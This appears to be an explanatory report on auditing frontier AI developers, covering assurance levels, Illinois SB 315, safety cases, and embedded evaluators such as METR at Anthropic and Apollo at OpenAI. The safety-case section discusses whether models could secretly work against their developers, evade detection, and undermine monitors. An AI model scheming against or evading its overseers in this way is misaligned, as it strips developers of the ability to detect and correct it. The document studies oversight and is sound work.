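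3. **The control worked over a period.** The auditor draws 60 alerts at random from the past year. If staff responded to all 60 in time, the true share of late responses is probably below 5%.
4. **The system is safe enough.** The auditor also needs evidence that the monitor raises an alert when it should and that 30 minutes is fast enough, and someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

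A developer could do perfectly on the third while its monitor missed most attacks, because the 60 alerts include only the attacks it detected. The sepsis model had the same problem, since hospitals had no reason to review patients without an alert.

SB 315 calls for roughly the second and third conclusions. An auditor can report that a developer substantially complied with the act without concluding that its models are safe, and newspaper readers may not notice the difference.

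Accountants also distinguish between two levels of assurance. An auditor giving **limited assurance** mainly asks questions and looks for anything that doesn't fit, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest a failure. An auditor giving **reasonable assurance** tests enough evidence to state an opinion that the company complied, with high confidence but no guarantee. Interviewing the head of security and reading a chart of response times might support limited assurance about the alerts. Reasonable assurance would require something like the 60 original log entries.

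SB 315 requires auditors to use generally accepted standards and best practices. Those standards are well developed for financial accounts, but they don't specify how many failed attacks on a model would justify reasonable assurance about its safeguards.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale designed for AI developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

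- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential material and less trust in the company's statements. The auditor examines risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet feasible. At the top level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

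They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An audit of released products alone would have missed most of the 2026 agent incidents, which supports their case for examining the whole company.

They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to expire automatically when any of them stops being true. If a hospital chatbot's provider replaced the underlying model in March, a finding from January would no longer count. Periodic audits would cover slow-moving matters such as governance. Major releases and incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated checks would monitor for changes in between. By this standard, an annual audit under SB 315 could be out of date for most of the year.

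Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if companies adopted its proposal. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and contributors didn't have to endorse all of it, but people who already work in a new industry naturally find the case for it stronger.

### Safety cases

An auditor needs an argument to examine before reaching the fourth conclusion, that a system is safe enough. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written them. The operator states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one, so a critic can point to the exact step that fails.

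OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, to examine part of such an argument. The question is whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and escape detection. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
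3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they did, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim relies on the fourth, because a search that finds no attempts means little if the monitors couldn't have detected them. The second claim relies on red-teaming, so it covers only attacks like those the testers tried.

The structure also affects how confident an assessor should be in the result. If the main claim needs all four supporting claims to be true, and the assessor is 90% sure of each independently, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If any one of them would be enough to prevent harm, the chance that at least one holds is 99.99%. The real figure is probably between the two, and the claims are unlikely to be independent, since one deceptive model could undermine several at once. A good safety case would explain which claims are essential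 and which are backups.

A safety case can also be a polished defence of a decision the company has already made. Its author chooses the claims and looks for evidence that supports them. An outside assessor is therefore most useful if they can add their own claims as well as evaluate the ones they receive.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

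Anthropic first named as an evaluator the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition, given its joint group with Anthropic.

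A stronger appointment followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR.

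OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues, with support from the published terms, that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because OpenAI decides what each evaluator needs to see.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
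| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Redactions of confidential material, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
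| Evaluator's reply | Can publicly dispute a redaction | Can explain how a redaction affects the conclusions |
| Information from staff | Staff can share it as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

The last row could matter most. For example, an OpenAI employee might tell Apollo that managers had ignored a warning. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and no document recorded it, Apollo could report the refusal but not the warning.

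Staff also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reported. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

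In a separate study, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also disclosed that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were missing.

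Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. METR's work began before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, so the programme's newer terms may produce fuller reports.

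The public still learned something from the study that it couldn't have learned otherwise. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic promised its own analysis. An outsider had compared a company's results with a limit the company had set, and Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to do this.

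### Capture, secrecy, skills and cost

An auditor who depends on a company for income or access may avoid upsetting it. METR is funded by donations rather than fees, but it still needs companies to give it access, and a company could choose a more lenient auditor next time. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat reported pollution more truthfully when a central fund paid them and they were assigned factories at random.

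Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a public-backed body to inspect the auditors. These rules would help, but paying auditors through a third party seems the most direct remedy. Illinois's SB 315 currently leaves the hiring of auditors to developers, but it already lets the state charge developers fees for administering the act. The state could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself.

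A full account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals and competitors, so there is good reason to withhold some details from the public. A regulator could still receive the unredacted report and at least check whether the redactions were fair. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Bank examiners, though, work for a public authority that can order changes. METR can publish its concerns, but it can't make Anthropic act on them.

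There are also too few qualified people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a complete audit, but six people can still examine a few important claims thoroughly if they report what they left out. Auditors can also hire specialists or work in groups. A lack of expertise wasn't always the problem in New York, where enforcement staff didn't consult the city's own technology office.

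Cost is the weakest objection for the companies SB 315 covers, which all have revenue above $500 million. It is much stronger for a hospital or a small employer, which couldn't house a team of evaluators and might reasonably share an audit of a common product. Experience with Local Law 144 suggests that the auditor's fee may not be the main expense, since employers paid for audits and then withheld them because publication carried legal risk. A legislature could bar the use of honest audits against companies in court, but that would take evidence away from rejected applicants. Requiring every covered employer to file its audit with the city would be fairer, because the city could see who had one and employers couldn't choose which results to show.

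New York's published bias audits reach the second level of evidence. An independent party did the calculations, but there was no pass mark, and most employers in the 2024 study had published nothing. METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to the fourth level, although readers can't see some of the findings that mattered most. The evidence from OpenAI's embedded evaluators stays at the first level until they publish their reports. SB 315 won't add any evidence before its audits begin in 2028.
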